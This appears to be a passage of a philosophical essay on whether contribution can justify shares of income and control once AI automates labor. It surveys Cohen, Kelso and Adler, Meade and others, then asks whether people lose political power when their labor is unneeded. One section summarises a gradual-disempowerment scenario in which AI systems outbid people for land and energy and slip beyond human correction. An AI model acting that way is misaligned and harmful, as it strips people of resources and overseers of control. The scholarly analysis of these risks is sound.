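In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum says that contract theories conflate the question of who chooses the principles of justice with the question of whom the principles are for. Bargainers who choose terms for their mutual advantage naturally choose terms for people like themselves. She proposes instead that human dignity entitles every citizen to a decent level of certain basic capabilities. Her list includes health, education and control over one's environment, by which she means taking part in the political choices that govern one's life and being able to hold property. People don't lose this right by being unproductive, though some may need a guardian to exercise it for them.

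That makes Nussbaum's view more useful here than an argument from need alone, since a need for food supports a claim to food but not to power. If people are entitled to take part in decisions that govern their lives, a system that made many of those decisions would have to be accountable to them. This doesn't imply that everyone should have a vote on every company's chatbot, and Nussbaum's list doesn't specify how much of AI it would cover.

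The comparison with disability also has limits. Most people who lost their jobs to machines would have no unusual needs, and could still vote, protest and raise children. Many disabled people also contribute a great deal once employers design jobs to suit them. Buchanan generalized this last point in *Choosing Who Will Be Disabled* (1996), arguing that whether someone can contribute depends both on her abilities and on the form of cooperation her society has chosen. Being unable to read, for example, is little disadvantage among hunters but a large one in an office.

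### Can mutual advantage include the vulnerable?

Peter Vanderschraaf argues in *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011) that a mutual advantage theory can give a share to people who do not contribute, which its critics assume it cannot do. People who benefit from cooperating with each other, he says, could make help for the vulnerable part of their terms.

A simple example shows how this could work, though the numbers aren't Vanderschraaf's. In every round, each able person receives help worth 3 from another able person. She also helps one able person and one vulnerable person who can never return the help, and loses 1 each time, so her net gain is 1 per round. Able people help another able person only if she has never refused anyone. If she refuses everyone in one round, she is better off by 2 in that round but loses the gain of 1 in every later round. Helping is therefore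 in her interest if she expects at least two more rounds on average. Purely selfish people would then help the vulnerable, even though the vulnerable contribute nothing and can't punish anyone.

Vanderschraaf shows that mutual advantage permits the decent rule, which answers the claim that it *must* exclude those who can't contribute. But the able could also agree to help only each other. That arrangement would be stable too, and they would gain 2 per round instead of 1, so people who care only about their own gains would prefer it.

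The arrangement also works only because able people need each other. If each of them had a machine that provided the same help, the others would have nothing to withhold from someone who refused to help the vulnerable, so the threat that kept her generous would disappear. Machines might make helping very easy, but a selfish person still wouldn't do it without getting something in return. Vanderschraaf's solution could survive among AI owners who depended on one another, for instance because one made chips and another generated electricity. Those owners would then decide whether to protect everyone else.

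### Marx on reward by labor

Karl Marx attacked capitalists' claim to what workers produce, but he accepted rewarding people according to their labor only as a temporary arrangement. In the *Critique of the Gotha Program*, written in 1875 about the platform of a German workers' party, he describes an early stage of communism in which each worker gets a certificate for the hours she has worked and exchanges it for goods that took as many hours to make. At this stage, no one can draw an income from owning a factory.

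Marx thought that paying people according to their work would be an advance on capitalism but still unfair, because it applies the same standard to people who differ. A stronger worker can do more in a day and so gets more, as if strength were a natural privilege. Two workers who do equal work get equal pay, but if one has four children to feed and the other has none, the second is much richer. Their needs differ, but their pay depends only on their work. Marx expected a later and wealthier society to replace this rule with the principle "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs."

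Even in the early stage of communism, Marx wouldn't have society distribute everything according to labor. He first sets aside what society needs to replace and expand its equipment, insure against accidents, and run schools and health services. He also sets aside a fund for people who are unable to work, so their support doesn't depend on reward by labor.

Automation would make these deductions the most important part of the scheme. Suppose that 100 people jointly own machines that make 1,000 units of goods, and ten of them still work, for equal hours. With no deductions, those ten would get 100 units each and the other ninety would get nothing. The labor rule would give a few people the output of machines that belong to everyone, and the ninety would depend entirely on a fund whose size does not depend on labor. Marx's description of the fund doesn't quite fit the ninety, since they are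 able to work but nobody needs them to.

Marx's slogan about needs covers who should get the goods, but not who should run the machines that make them. He comes closer to that question at the start of the *Critique*, where he objects to the party's claim that labor is the source of all wealth. He says that nature is also a source, and that someone who owns only his ability to work needs the permission of those who own the land and tools to work, and therefore to live. Under capitalism the owners usually give permission because they want his labor, but after full automation they would have little reason to.

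### Able and Infirm

G. A. Cohen reversed the situation by giving the person who can't work the power to refuse permission. *Self-Ownership, World Ownership, and Equality* (Cohen 1986) argues against the libertarian Robert Nozick, who held that people own themselves and their abilities, so nobody may force them to help others. Libertarians usually take this to justify large inequalities, because talented people may keep what their talents earn, and Cohen asked whether that follows.

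G. A. Cohen imagines a world with two people, Able and Infirm. Able can farm, and Infirm can produce nothing. Each owns himself, but they own the land jointly, so neither may use it without the other's consent. Both are rational and care only about themselves.

If Able can grow enough for only one person, Infirm dies, and has no reason except spite to stop Able from farming. If Able can grow just enough for two, Infirm refuses to let him farm unless he feeds them both, and Able agrees because he would otherwise starve. If Able can grow more than that, they bargain over the surplus, and Able's talent gives him no advantage. He contributes his labor and his consent while Infirm contributes only his consent, but they can't produce food unless both take part. Cohen compares them to two people, one with 100 dollars and the other with 1, who want to buy something that costs 101. They need each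 other equally, so the richer one can't insist on a larger share just because he is putting in more.

Infirm gets his share because he has a right to say no, which he holds before anyone has produced anything. The machine example shows how much such a right could be worth. Suppose that workers have become as unproductive as Infirm, the machines make 1,000, and the two sides split any gain from agreement equally. If the owner holds all the land, labor gets nothing. If labor instead holds a veto over all of it, the owner can make nothing without labor's consent, so labor gets 500 despite contributing nothing to the work.

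Dividing the land equally would give labor less than a veto over all of it would. If each side owned half and output were proportional to land, the owner could make 500 on her own half. Renting labor's half would add another 500, of which labor would get 250. If the owner had no use for more land, labor would get nothing, whereas a veto would keep its value as long as the others wanted to do anything at all.

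Several writers, including Richard Epstein and Tom Palmer, attacked Cohen's example of Able and Infirm. *Self- and World-Ownership* (1998) defends Cohen by arguing that they misunderstood the example's purpose. Cohen used it to show that owning yourself doesn't settle how much you may keep, because that also depends on who owns the things you work with. He didn't need to show that the earth really belongs to everyone jointly.

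Still, anyone applying the lesson to AI has to explain why people should have such a veto. The case is strongest for land, minerals and other things that nobody made. It is weaker for the machines, because their builders can ask why Infirm should have a say over something that wouldn't exist if they hadn't built it. But machines need land and energy, so a right over those would give people some say over the machines too. Infirm would have this say without having to count as a contributor. Louis Kelso and Mortimer Adler instead wanted more people to own capital so that more people would count as contributors.

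Cohen recognized that under joint ownership, Able owns himself in name only, because he needs Infirm's consent to do anything. He replied that libertarians cannot consistently object to this, because a worker without property is in the same situation when he has to find an employer to survive. That is a good point against Nozick, but a poor reason to give every person on Earth a veto over AI. Eight billion people with vetoes would deadlock. Voting would avoid this, but a majority could outvote the people who most needed protection.

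The bargain also depends on Able being unable to outlast Infirm. Cohen assumes in a note that without production Able would die no later than Infirm, because otherwise Able could wait for Infirm to die and take everything. An AI company with large reserves could outlast people with no savings. Infirm's veto also matters only if Able respects it or someone else enforces it. If Able started plowing anyway, Infirm would be in the position of Hume's creatures.

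### When the excluded are nearly everyone

The people in these older cases were usually a minority, or at least the philosophers treated them as one. Full automation would put most of humanity in their position. The reductio's validity doesn't depend on how many people are excluded, since wronging even one infant is already a problem for a theory. But the larger number takes away a defender of mutual advantage's easy reply that justice covers the great majority and charity takes care of the rest. If justice covered ten owners and charity covered everyone else, it would be odd to call the owners' agreement the justice of that society.

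Large numbers also matter because, on Hume's and Gauthier's theories, people who gain nothing from the rules have no reason to obey them. A society can easily restrain one such person but not a billion, and on Hume's view the billion's power to cause trouble would give them a claim to justice again. If machines could also guard the owners, the same people would lose that claim without having changed. It is hard to accept a theory on which groups *should* lose their rights when they lose that power, whether or not historians find that they do.

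Most people would also have contributed until recently. Gauthier doesn't regard care for the elderly as a problem for his theory, because he thinks they earned it through their earlier work. A bookkeeper who loses her job to an AI system at 45 could likewise argue that she earned support through her first twenty years of work. But workers have a selfish reason to support the elderly only if they expect younger workers to support them in turn, and after full automation there would be no younger workers. Her argument also wouldn't apply to her grandchildren, who would never have held a job.

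Nobody caused Infirm's disability, but people are building the machines that would make other people's work unnecessary. Gauthier's rule against worsening others' positions rules out surprisingly little of this. When labor's income falls from 60 to 25, it is still above the 20 that labor would make if the owner didn't exist, so by his measure the owner has harmed no one. If she also buys up the land and labor's income falls to 15, she has harmed labor. Nozick uses a similar test. According to Cohen, he would say that people without property whose labor nobody wants to buy have no grievance even if they die, because they would have died without private property too. That isn't true of people who could have lived off land that someone else now owns. Even so, both tests would protect only an income of 20 for labor, however much the machines produced.

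In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), Buchanan and three co-authors compare a society's choice of how to cooperate with choosing a card game for a group that includes small children. If the adults pick bridge, the children can't play. The adults have a legitimate interest in a more demanding game, just as everyone has an interest in what better machines could produce, so the children shouldn't always get their way. But the children also have an interest in the choice, and it would make no sense to weigh that interest by how well they play bridge.

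## Can the contribution principle be repaired?

Defenders of the contribution principle could answer the card-game objection by bringing everyone into the game. People whose work nobody needs could still contribute to production if they owned some of the machines. Louis Kelso, a corporate lawyer, and the philosopher Mortimer Adler developed this answer in detail in *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958). They accepted that automation could make most people's work almost worthless, but they still wanted to reward everyone strictly by contribution.

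### Crusoe's island

Kelso and Adler hold that a person can contribute to production only through something she owns, such as land, tools or simply her ability to work. In their example, Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, has a right to everything he makes. He then enslaves Friday, in violation of Friday's natural rights, and hires Smith. Friday, the goat, the dog and the tools all help with production, but Crusoe owns them, so he gets the credit for what they produce. Smith owns his labor, so if it accounts for a tenth of the value of the island's output, he should get a tenth of it.

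The example assumes that owners deserve credit for whatever their property makes, which Mulligan denied in the case of the heir. Kelso and Adler accept that, on this assumption, slave owners who received most of what a slave economy produced would be getting the right share, because their property produced it. They condemn that economy because nobody should own a slave. But their rule for dividing the product gives no reason to object to slavery, so whether the result is just depends on a separate account of who should own what.

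In their view, free competition is the only impartial way to measure what a contribution is worth. As machines improve, the competitive wage for ordinary labor could fall to subsistence or below. If Smith marries and has five children, a tenth of the output may no longer support his household, and anything more Crusoe gives him is charity.

To prevent this, they add two principles to reward by contribution. The principle of participation requires that every household be able to earn a decent living by contributing to production, which in an automated economy usually means owning capital. The principle of limitation forbids anyone to own so much capital that other households can't earn a living this way. It sets no limit on owning consumer goods.

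They derive participation from the right to life. A right to live means little without a right to obtain food and shelter, and they think people should be able to earn these rather than just receive them. When human labor did most of the work, every free person owned the means to earn a living. Once machines do most of it, the same right requires a share in the machines. For this reason they reject a general right to a living wage, which they think would amount to a right to keep production dependent on labor.

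### How much do machines contribute?

Kelso and Adler estimated that capital produced more than 90 percent of American wealth, while labor received about 70 percent of the income. They thought unions, redistributive taxes and government spending on full employment were giving workers income that capital had earned. In *Louis Kelso*, a profile in *The Nation*, Sherrill (1970) gave a smaller figure, reporting Kelso's argument that capital accounted for 70 percent of production and received only 30 percent of the proceeds.

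Economists scorned Kelso's theory. TIME's *The Man Who Would Make Everybody Richer* quotes Milton Friedman calling it a crackpot theory in which capital is exploited instead of labor, "Marx stood on its head." Kelso answered, "Damn right—and what's wrong with that?" Paul Samuelson told the US Congress that Kelso's ideas were a "cranky fad", according to a blog post by Kelso's supporters at the Global Justice Movement (2025).

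A better objection than these insults is that the 90 percent figure measures physical work. Kelso and Adler cite an estimate that human muscles supply about 1 percent of the energy used in production, but their own test of what a contribution is worth is what it would earn under free competition, and they admit that no statistics show this for labor. They also argue that if one of two otherwise identical economies has draft animals, its extra output is due to the animals, so its workers deserve no more than the other's. But a worker with an ox may add more to the harvest than a worker without one.

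In the small economy of growing and delivering food, if each unit of compute counts as one worker, people do about 1 percent of the work when machines only grow food, but they earn half the income. Once machines can do both jobs, people do 3.8 percent of the work and earn 3.8 percent of the income. Kelso and Adler's way of measuring contribution was therefore a poor guide to the economy of 1958, but it would be roughly right under full automation.

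They also underestimated how many people would need capital. They thought machines could take over mechanical work but not the creative work of technicians and managers, whose contribution would grow. That exception looks temporary given Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research and development Claude now leads.

### Why should anyone get the capital?

Suppose a new law gives Anne and Beth a third of Carl's robot each. On Kelso and Adler's view, each woman then deserves a third of what it produces. But nothing she contributed explains why she should have a third of the robot. If she got it because she needs to eat, her claim rests on need. If she got it because of something she had contributed earlier, we have to ask how she acquired the property she used for that contribution, and the same question arises for each contribution before it. Someone who has only ever owned labor that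 nobody needs has no earlier contribution to base a claim on.

Kelso and Adler openly base participation on the right to life. They could say that contribution was meant to settle only how people should divide what they produce from a fair start, not what each person starts with. This position is reasonable and resembles Mulligan's requirement of equal opportunity. But it makes contribution secondary, because a person who can no longer earn a living by working has a claim to capital as a human being before she has a claim to what that capital produces.

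They have a good reason for giving people capital rather than an allowance. Adler argues in the book's preface that people whose living depends on the will of an employer or an official are not economically free. But this reason too is about freedom, and it would equally support a guaranteed payment that nobody could take away.

Kelso also answered that people would buy the capital on credit and repay the loan from the capital's earnings, so it wouldn't be a gift. According to *The Kelso Institute*, a page from CLEO, a Rutgers University library on employee ownership, he invented the employee stock ownership plan in 1956 so that workers at a newspaper chain could buy out its retiring owners. The plan lets people without savings buy shares in their employer and pay for them out of future dividends.

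Sherrill describes Kelso's plan to extend this to the whole country. American companies were adding about 60 billion dollars of new capital a year, enough to give 15 million families 4,000 dollars' worth each. After five years, each family would own shares worth 20,000 dollars and receive about 4,000 dollars a year in dividends. Nobody would take anything from existing owners. Companies would stop paying corporate income tax but have to pay out all their earnings, which Kelso thought would produce dividends of about 20 percent.

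How well this works depends on the gap between the dividend and the interest on the loan. A family that borrows 100 dollars at 5 percent interest and receives 20 dollars a year in dividends can repay the loan in six years. If the dividend is only 5 dollars a year, it covers only the interest, and the family never repays any of the 100 dollars it borrowed.

That gap brings back the regress. If anyone could borrow at 5 percent and earn a safe 20 percent, existing owners would do it too and bid up share prices until most of the gain disappeared. To keep the gain for poor families, the government would have to reserve the shares or the cheap loans for them. That privilege is worth money, and the families haven't earned it by contributing. The tax exemption is also a public benefit that someone else would have to pay for. Stumpff Morrison (2010), in *Fifty Years of Utopia*, found that tax subsidies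 have helped employee stock ownership plans remain prominent in the United States, although mainstream economists reject the arguments behind the plans.

Kelso defended such privileges by comparing his plan to the Homestead Act, under which the US government gave public land to new owners. He asked why the government should grant oil and broadcasting licenses to millionaires when it could use them to help people who had no capital. That is a good question, but it is about how to share public property. The regress doesn't favor existing owners either, since whether they deserve credit for what their machines make also depends on how they acquired the machines.

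So the plan can support a claim to income, but its support for a claim to control is much weaker. Kelso and Adler define property as including the right to control it, so every household would have some votes. But their principles guarantee only enough capital for a decent living. Suppose a hundred workers need 100 a year between them. They need a tenth of the shares if the machines make 1,000 a year, but only a thousandth if the machines make 100,000. Someone else could then hold the other 99.9 percent of the votes without violating either principle. Kelso told Sherrill, while describing a supporter's case for employee share plans, that such plans give management the voting power.

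Kelso and Adler thought everyone should have an equal vote because people are equal by nature, and that public offices should go to those best able to fill them. If control of AI is a form of political power, their view implies that it should be based on equal citizenship and ability rather than contribution.

### Owning property without having to deserve it

The British economist James Meade worried about the same future but didn't try to show that anyone would deserve the income from machines. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, Meade (1964) pointed out that a wage both signals to employers how scarce labor is, so that they use it well, and determines what workers have to live on. For employers to use labor well, the wage should equal what one more worker would add to output. That amount can be very low even when output per person is high.

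Meade's starkest example was Mauritius, an island with a fast-growing population and large sugar estates. With extreme overpopulation, one more worker would add nothing to output, so the efficient wage would be zero and all the income would go to the owners of land and machines. He feared that automation could turn Britain into a rich version of Mauritius, a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise" where most people competed to be servants to a few enormously wealthy owners.

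He used a simple formula to show how much would depend on ownership:

i = p(1 − q) + lq

Here q is the labor share, p is a group's share of all property income, l is its share of all earnings, and i is its share of total income. In the United Kingdom in 1959, the 5 percent of people with the highest incomes received about 66 percent of property income and 17 percent of earnings. With a labor share of 85 percent, they got 24 percent of all income. If the labor share fell to 75 percent, they would get 29 percent. If it fell to zero while ownership stayed the same, they would get 66 percent.

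Meade thought that forcing wages up would cost some people their jobs or leave others competing for worse ones. Taxing the rich to support everyone else would let wages stay at the efficient level, but very high taxes would discourage work and investment. They would also leave the distribution of property unchanged. A person with property can turn down a bad employer and stand up to an official because she can live on her savings for a while, so unequal property means unequal power even if incomes are equal. He recommended studying two alternatives more closely: a socialist state and a "property-owning democracy" in which everyone holds a moderate amount of property.

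This avoids the regress because Meade doesn't claim that people must contribute to deserve property. He wants to spread ownership because it would be fairer and make people more independent. Wages can still match what workers add, as Clark predicted, but that wouldn't show what anyone deserves.

A harder problem for Meade is keeping ownership equal. By his formula, a person's property grows each year at the rate S(E + VK)/K, where K is the value of the property, V is the rate of return on it, E is earnings from work, and S is the fraction of income saved. Suppose two people each earn 10 from work, save a tenth of their total income and get a 5 percent return. If one owns 100 and the other 10,000, the smaller property grows by 1.5 percent a year and the larger by about 0.5 percent, so the relative gap narrows.

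Full automation would remove the earnings that let the smaller owner catch up, so both properties would grow by 0.5 percent a year. Meade also notes that large properties earn higher returns and that people with higher incomes tend to save a larger share. If the richer person earned an 8 percent return and saved 30 percent of it, her property would grow by 2.4 percent a year, and the ratio between the two properties would double about every 37 years. Even if everyone started equal, someone who got ahead by luck could keep pulling away. To stay equal, a society would have to keep redistributing, for instance by taxing large gifts and inheritances, as Meade said Sweden already did.

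Meade's proposal supports a claim to income, and it protects control more than Kelso and Adler's does because he cares about how much power property brings as well as whether it provides a living. But he expected most people to pool their property in investment trusts and insurance companies, where specialists would choose the investments. People could own the AI companies equally and still leave the decisions to a few fund managers.

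### Leaving the rest to charity

A defender of contribution could instead accept that most people would be owed almost nothing and rely on the generosity of owners. Under full automation, generosity would cost owners very little. In the earlier example with a hundred times as many machines, the owner produces 100,000 alone. Giving away 1 percent of that would provide labor with 1,000, ten times what the whole economy produced before automation.

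The best argument for relying on charity is that it would be cheap, but the owner could still stop giving at any time or attach any conditions she liked. Kelso and Adler allow charity only for people who still can't earn a living once the economy is just. They quote the writer W. Stark, who thought a society could survive without charity but not without justice. If nearly everyone lived on charity, society could no longer survive without it, because most people would die if it stopped. Relying on charity therefore preserves the contributors' claims to both income and control, and gives everyone else no claim to either.

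### Credit for past work

A defender could also give people credit for the work they did before machines replaced them, as in the bookkeeper's case.

Kelso and Adler reject this kind of claim. They regard production as a current activity with a current reward, so someone who makes a tool and sells it has no further claim on what the buyer does with it. By the same reasoning, an engineer paid to design a chip can't later claim part of what the chip produces. This reply is strong when people got a fair price for their work, but weaker when they weren't paid or couldn't foresee how others would use it, as with many of the writers whose words trained language models.

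Kelso and Adler also consider scientific knowledge, which contributes to everything machines make but which nobody pays for once patents expire. They say this knowledge belongs to everyone, but only those who put it to use should share the proceeds. They compare this to the first taming of animals, when people who had the same chance but did nothing had no claim to the herds.

But the comparison works only if everyone really has the chance. Published instructions for training an AI system are of little use to someone who can't afford the compute. Kelso and Adler accept that society may have a duty to give everyone an equal opportunity to use common knowledge, citing free schools and libraries as examples. If only people with compute could use that knowledge productively, the same duty could require giving everyone access to compute. That access would give people some control over what AI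 does for them, but their claim to it would rest on equal opportunity rather than contribution.

A worker who bought shares out of her wages has a better claim than one who only worked, because she gave up spending so that others could build machines. But savings were very unequal even when most people had jobs. Meade reports that the wealthiest 5 percent of the British population owned 75 percent of personal property in 1960. People born after full automation would get shares only if someone gave or left them some, and Kelso and Adler hold that nobody has a natural right to receive an inheritance. Counting past work and saving therefore supports an income for people who have already worked and some control for those who hold voting shares, but neither for most people in later generations.

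### A principle for a world that needs workers

The contribution principle may never have been meant for an economy that needs little human work. In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns imagine a society in which machines do most paid and unpaid work. They ask whether people would lose something valuable if they could no longer do useful work for others, but their reasoning also bears on how to divide what the machines make.

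They argue that people could still find income, skill, friendship and meaning outside work, but couldn't contribute to society outside it, because they define work as doing something that meets other people's needs. Building a house as a game wouldn't count as contributing if anyone who needed a house could get one from a robot. But they think contributing would also matter less. We now value it because we depend on one another's work and each of us has to do a part. If we stopped depending on one another in that way, we would have less reason to tie people's worth to what they contribute.

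A defender could say the same about shares. Giving more to those who do more is fair when people need one another's work, and it encourages them to keep working. Both reasons become much weaker when hardly anyone's work is needed. Defenders who set the principle aside in that case would therefore not seem to be doing so only because they dislike the result.

The main difficulty is deciding when the principle stops applying. In Restrepo's model, human effort never becomes worthless. It is also not obvious that reward by contribution is fair when the labor share is 50 percent but unfair at 3.8 percent. Owners would want to keep the principle for as long as possible, and workers might want to drop it much sooner.

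Some work might also still need people. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think machines will be able to feed and bathe a child but not love her, so parents and other carers would still have work to do. They want people to share this work equally, partly because women now do a disproportionate share of unpaid care. A carer could deserve thanks or pay, but raising a child well doesn't seem to be a reason to give someone more say over AI than a person without children.

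Limiting the principle in this way avoids the reductio by dropping the claim that leads to it. Under full automation, contribution would then give neither most people nor the owners of AI a claim to income or control, so the owners would need some other argument for keeping what the machines make.

### Contribution above a guaranteed minimum

A more common answer is to guarantee everyone a minimum and divide only the rest by contribution. This is compatible with David Miller's pluralist view that different principles of justice suit different forms of association.

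In the example with 1,030 units of output, suppose each of the hundred workers is guaranteed 1 unit, which is more than the 0.6 each received before automation. If the parties divide the remaining 930 in proportion to their Shapley values, labor gets about 23 more, for a total of 123. With a hundred times as many machines, labor's total is only 125 out of 100,030. If the total guarantee instead grew to a fifth of output, labor would receive about 20,000, but almost none of it would be because of what workers contributed.

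The answer therefore works for income, but almost entirely because of the minimum. Contribution now mainly serves to give the owner the rest. Miller's pluralism doesn't by itself settle how large the minimum should be, and under full automation its size would matter far more to most people than any reward for work.

Many people who expect automation to eliminate jobs propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that is large enough to cover basic needs. Nieswandt (2020), in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, argues that the usual case for it is less radical than it looks. Owners would support the people whom machines have replaced, but they would keep the machines and the right to what the machines produce. The public would still see the owners' income as merited and everyone else's as help for the needy, much like welfare today.

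Her criticism applies to a minimum based only on need. She notes that there may be other good arguments for a basic income. Someone who thought everyone owned part of the land or the knowledge behind AI could describe the payment as a return on what people already own. The amount could be the same, but people who receive a return on their property don't have to present themselves as needy.

Nieswandt also doubts that machines will eliminate most work. She imagines a shoe factory where a hundred workers make 2,000 pairs a day. New robots halve the time each pair takes, but a person still has to finish every shoe. The owner could send half the workers home, but keeping them all and selling 4,000 pairs is more profitable. Nieswandt argues that competition has usually led owners to increase output instead of reducing work, and that shorter working hours came from strikes and laws, not machines.

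According to Michael Barr, AI has displaced relatively few workers so far, which is consistent with Nieswandt's argument. But her example depends on the robot needing a person to finish the shoe. If another robot could do that more cheaply, the owner could make 4,000 pairs without hiring anyone. Nieswandt thought such general ability was speculative, and cited a view among researchers in 2019 that AI would be limited to narrow and repetitive tasks. AI agents' rapid progress on the varied freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index shows that this view is out of date. Her point about competition explains why automation need not cause unemployment while people can still do something machines can't, but it is much less reassuring about what happens after that.

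She adds that if privately owned machines did everything, it would make no sense to tax the owners so that former workers could buy the owners' products, because the owners might as well give the products away. She is right that the owners as a group wouldn't profit from such payments. But the payments would still let the workers eat and choose what to buy, which is a reason to make them.

A basic income wouldn't give anyone a say in what the machines do. Miller's pluralism can, because it treats citizens as equals whatever they contribute, but the claim to control then rests on equal citizenship rather than contribution. A defender of the contribution principle could still let contribution decide how a company divides its profits and who manages its ordinary business. But contribution wouldn't settle which choices about AI belong to the company and which belong to citizens.

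## Do people lose political power when their labor is no longer needed?

Equal citizenship gives people a say over AI only as long as governments respect their votes. Governments do so partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and some writers on AI fear that citizens will lose their power once machines can meet these needs. History only partly supports this fear. Autocrats who rely on oil money have been slower to share power, but established democracies have usually stayed democratic after finding oil. And in nineteenth-century Europe, poor people won the vote mainly by threatening revolt, which people can do whether or not anyone needs their labor.

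### From being needed to having a say

An employer who needs workers has to keep them from quitting or going on strike. A government funded by taxes collects more when people earn more, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads and honest courts. Rulers also need soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. These needs give people bargaining power, which they have used to win higher wages, public services and the right to vote. If machines can do the work, owners and rulers lose little by refusing such demands. In the small economy of growing and delivering food, losing half the workers hardly mattered once machines could do both jobs.

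Taxes work in a similar way. Suppose a government takes a quarter of all income and is considering a school program that costs 3 units a year and raises workers' earnings by 30 percent. In the example of labor and the machine owner, labor gets 60 before automation, so the program brings in 4.5 in extra taxes and pays for itself. After automation, labor gets 25, so the program would bring in only 1.9 and lose money, even if schooling still raised earnings by 30 percent. The government's total revenue would have risen from 25 to 257.5, so it could afford the program more easily than before, but it would no longer have a financial reason to pay for it.

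Mick Moore, in *Revenue, State Formation and Quality of Governance*, sets out the historical version of this argument, in which rulers' dependence on taxes, the rise of representative government and the strength states needed to survive wars reinforced one another. Governments in many poorer countries today rely on oil, minerals or foreign aid instead of taxes, and scholars in a growing literature attribute some of those countries' political problems to this.

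### Two accounts of what AI would change

Two works from 2025 apply this reasoning to AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labor and thought to function, which limits how badly they can treat people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than elections in the case of states, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

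They expect AI to weaken this dependence in several parts of government. Taxes would come from AI companies' profits instead of citizens' wages. Police forces and armies would need fewer people who might refuse an order, and better surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to tell them what the law is.

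People could lose political power without anyone planning it. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions would lose business to companies that don't, and countries would face the same pressure from their rivals. People could become richer while losing influence. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues also warn that redistribution could backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the government while the government depends less on them. A basic income would then be an incomplete answer to automation, because it would replace lost income but leave people more vulnerable to the government that pays them.

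Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse." Drago and Laine think governments and companies care about ordinary people because those people make them money and can affect who stays in power. AI that replaces labor would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

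In response to people who expect some jobs to remain human, they argue that most parents would probably want a human teacher for their children, but that this preference doesn't give a government a reason to fund schools. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies approached that share of revenue, they would take it as a sign that the curse had arrived.

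The accounts differ most over who would end up in charge. Drago and Laine expect governments and the owners of AI to hold the power, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think even owners and politicians could lose control to AI systems that nobody can follow or correct. They also give culture a large role. If AI systems produce most news and entertainment and become many people's closest companions, people may find it harder to see what they are losing or to organize against it. Drago and Laine mostly discuss money and force, so they put more hope in keeping people economically useful.

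*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises an objection that applies to both. It points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. But people who still have power could interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion before most people had lost their jobs. That could happen, but lobbying often fails, and neither work estimates how much of people's power comes from being needed.

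### Why elites gave up their monopoly on the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich people who controlled a government would let poor people vote, knowing the poor would vote for higher taxes, because the rich feared revolution and had no other way to make a convincing promise of future redistribution.

We can illustrate their model with 100 people. Eighty poor people have an income of 1 each and twenty rich people have 16 each, so total income is 400. If the poor revolt, they take everything, but the fighting destroys 60 percent of the economy. That leaves 160, or 2 for each poor person, in every later year. The government can tax at most half of income, because people facing a higher rate would switch to untaxed work at home that pays half as much. At that rate it collects 200 and pays each person 2.

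| | Each poor person's income | Each rich person's income |
|---|---|---|
| The rich concede nothing | 1 | 16 |
| The rich pay only when revolt threatens | 2.5 in dangerous years, 1 in others | 10 in dangerous years, 16 in others |
| Revolution | 2 | 0 |
| Everyone votes on taxes | 2.5 | 10 |

Suppose poor people can organize a revolt only in about one year out of ten, perhaps during a war or a slump. In such a year, the rich can offer to pay the full tax from then on, but nobody can make them keep paying once the danger of revolt has passed. Poor people know this, so they expect an income of 2.5 in dangerous years and 1 in the others. If they value each coming year at nine-tenths of the one before, the promise is worth as much to them as a steady income of about 1.3. They reject the promise because a revolution would give them 2.

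Voting solves this problem because it lets poor people set the tax themselves every year. They get 2.5 and have no reason to revolt, and the rich keep 10 each instead of losing everything.

In the model, poor people who can often threaten revolt can end up with an income but no control of the government. If they can threaten revolt in eight years out of ten, the promise of payments is worth about 2.2 a year to them, which is more than they would get from a revolution. The rich can then prevent a revolution by paying them, and stay in power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century without becoming a democracy.

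Their evidence comes mainly from Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Riots and mass protests preceded Britain's 1832 reform, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". An economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park preceded the 1867 reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. German democracy followed army revolts at the end of the First World War. Sweden's conservatives rejected full male suffrage in 1917 but accepted it the next year, after an economic crisis and protests they saw as a revolutionary threat.

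Redistribution followed. British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. But an industrial economy also needed educated workers, so employers' needs could explain the increase in schooling as easily as poor people's votes could.

Acemoglu and Robinson consider two other explanations for why elites extended the vote: Enlightenment ideas and the hope of winning elections. Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, so they don't easily explain why Sweden and Germany extended the vote so much later than Britain. It also seems unlikely that British Conservatives extended the vote in 1867 to win elections, because their reform increased the number of voters by 145 percent in the towns and only 45 percent in the countryside, where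 they had most of their support, and they lost the next election.

These replies are persuasive for Britain, but four countries are a small sample. Unrest was common in the nineteenth century, so a historian can find some before almost any reform. The two economists acknowledge that the evidence from the United States is more mixed, and attribute British women's right to vote mostly to changing attitudes. The suffragettes organized serious unrest but didn't threaten a revolution.

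### Could people still revolt after automation?

In this model, poor people's leverage comes from what they could seize or destroy, so they could have it without producing anything. Work still helped in practice, because factories brought together people who could organize, and workers could strike, as Swedish workers did in support of the vote before the reform of 1909. But an unemployed crowd can also threaten a government.

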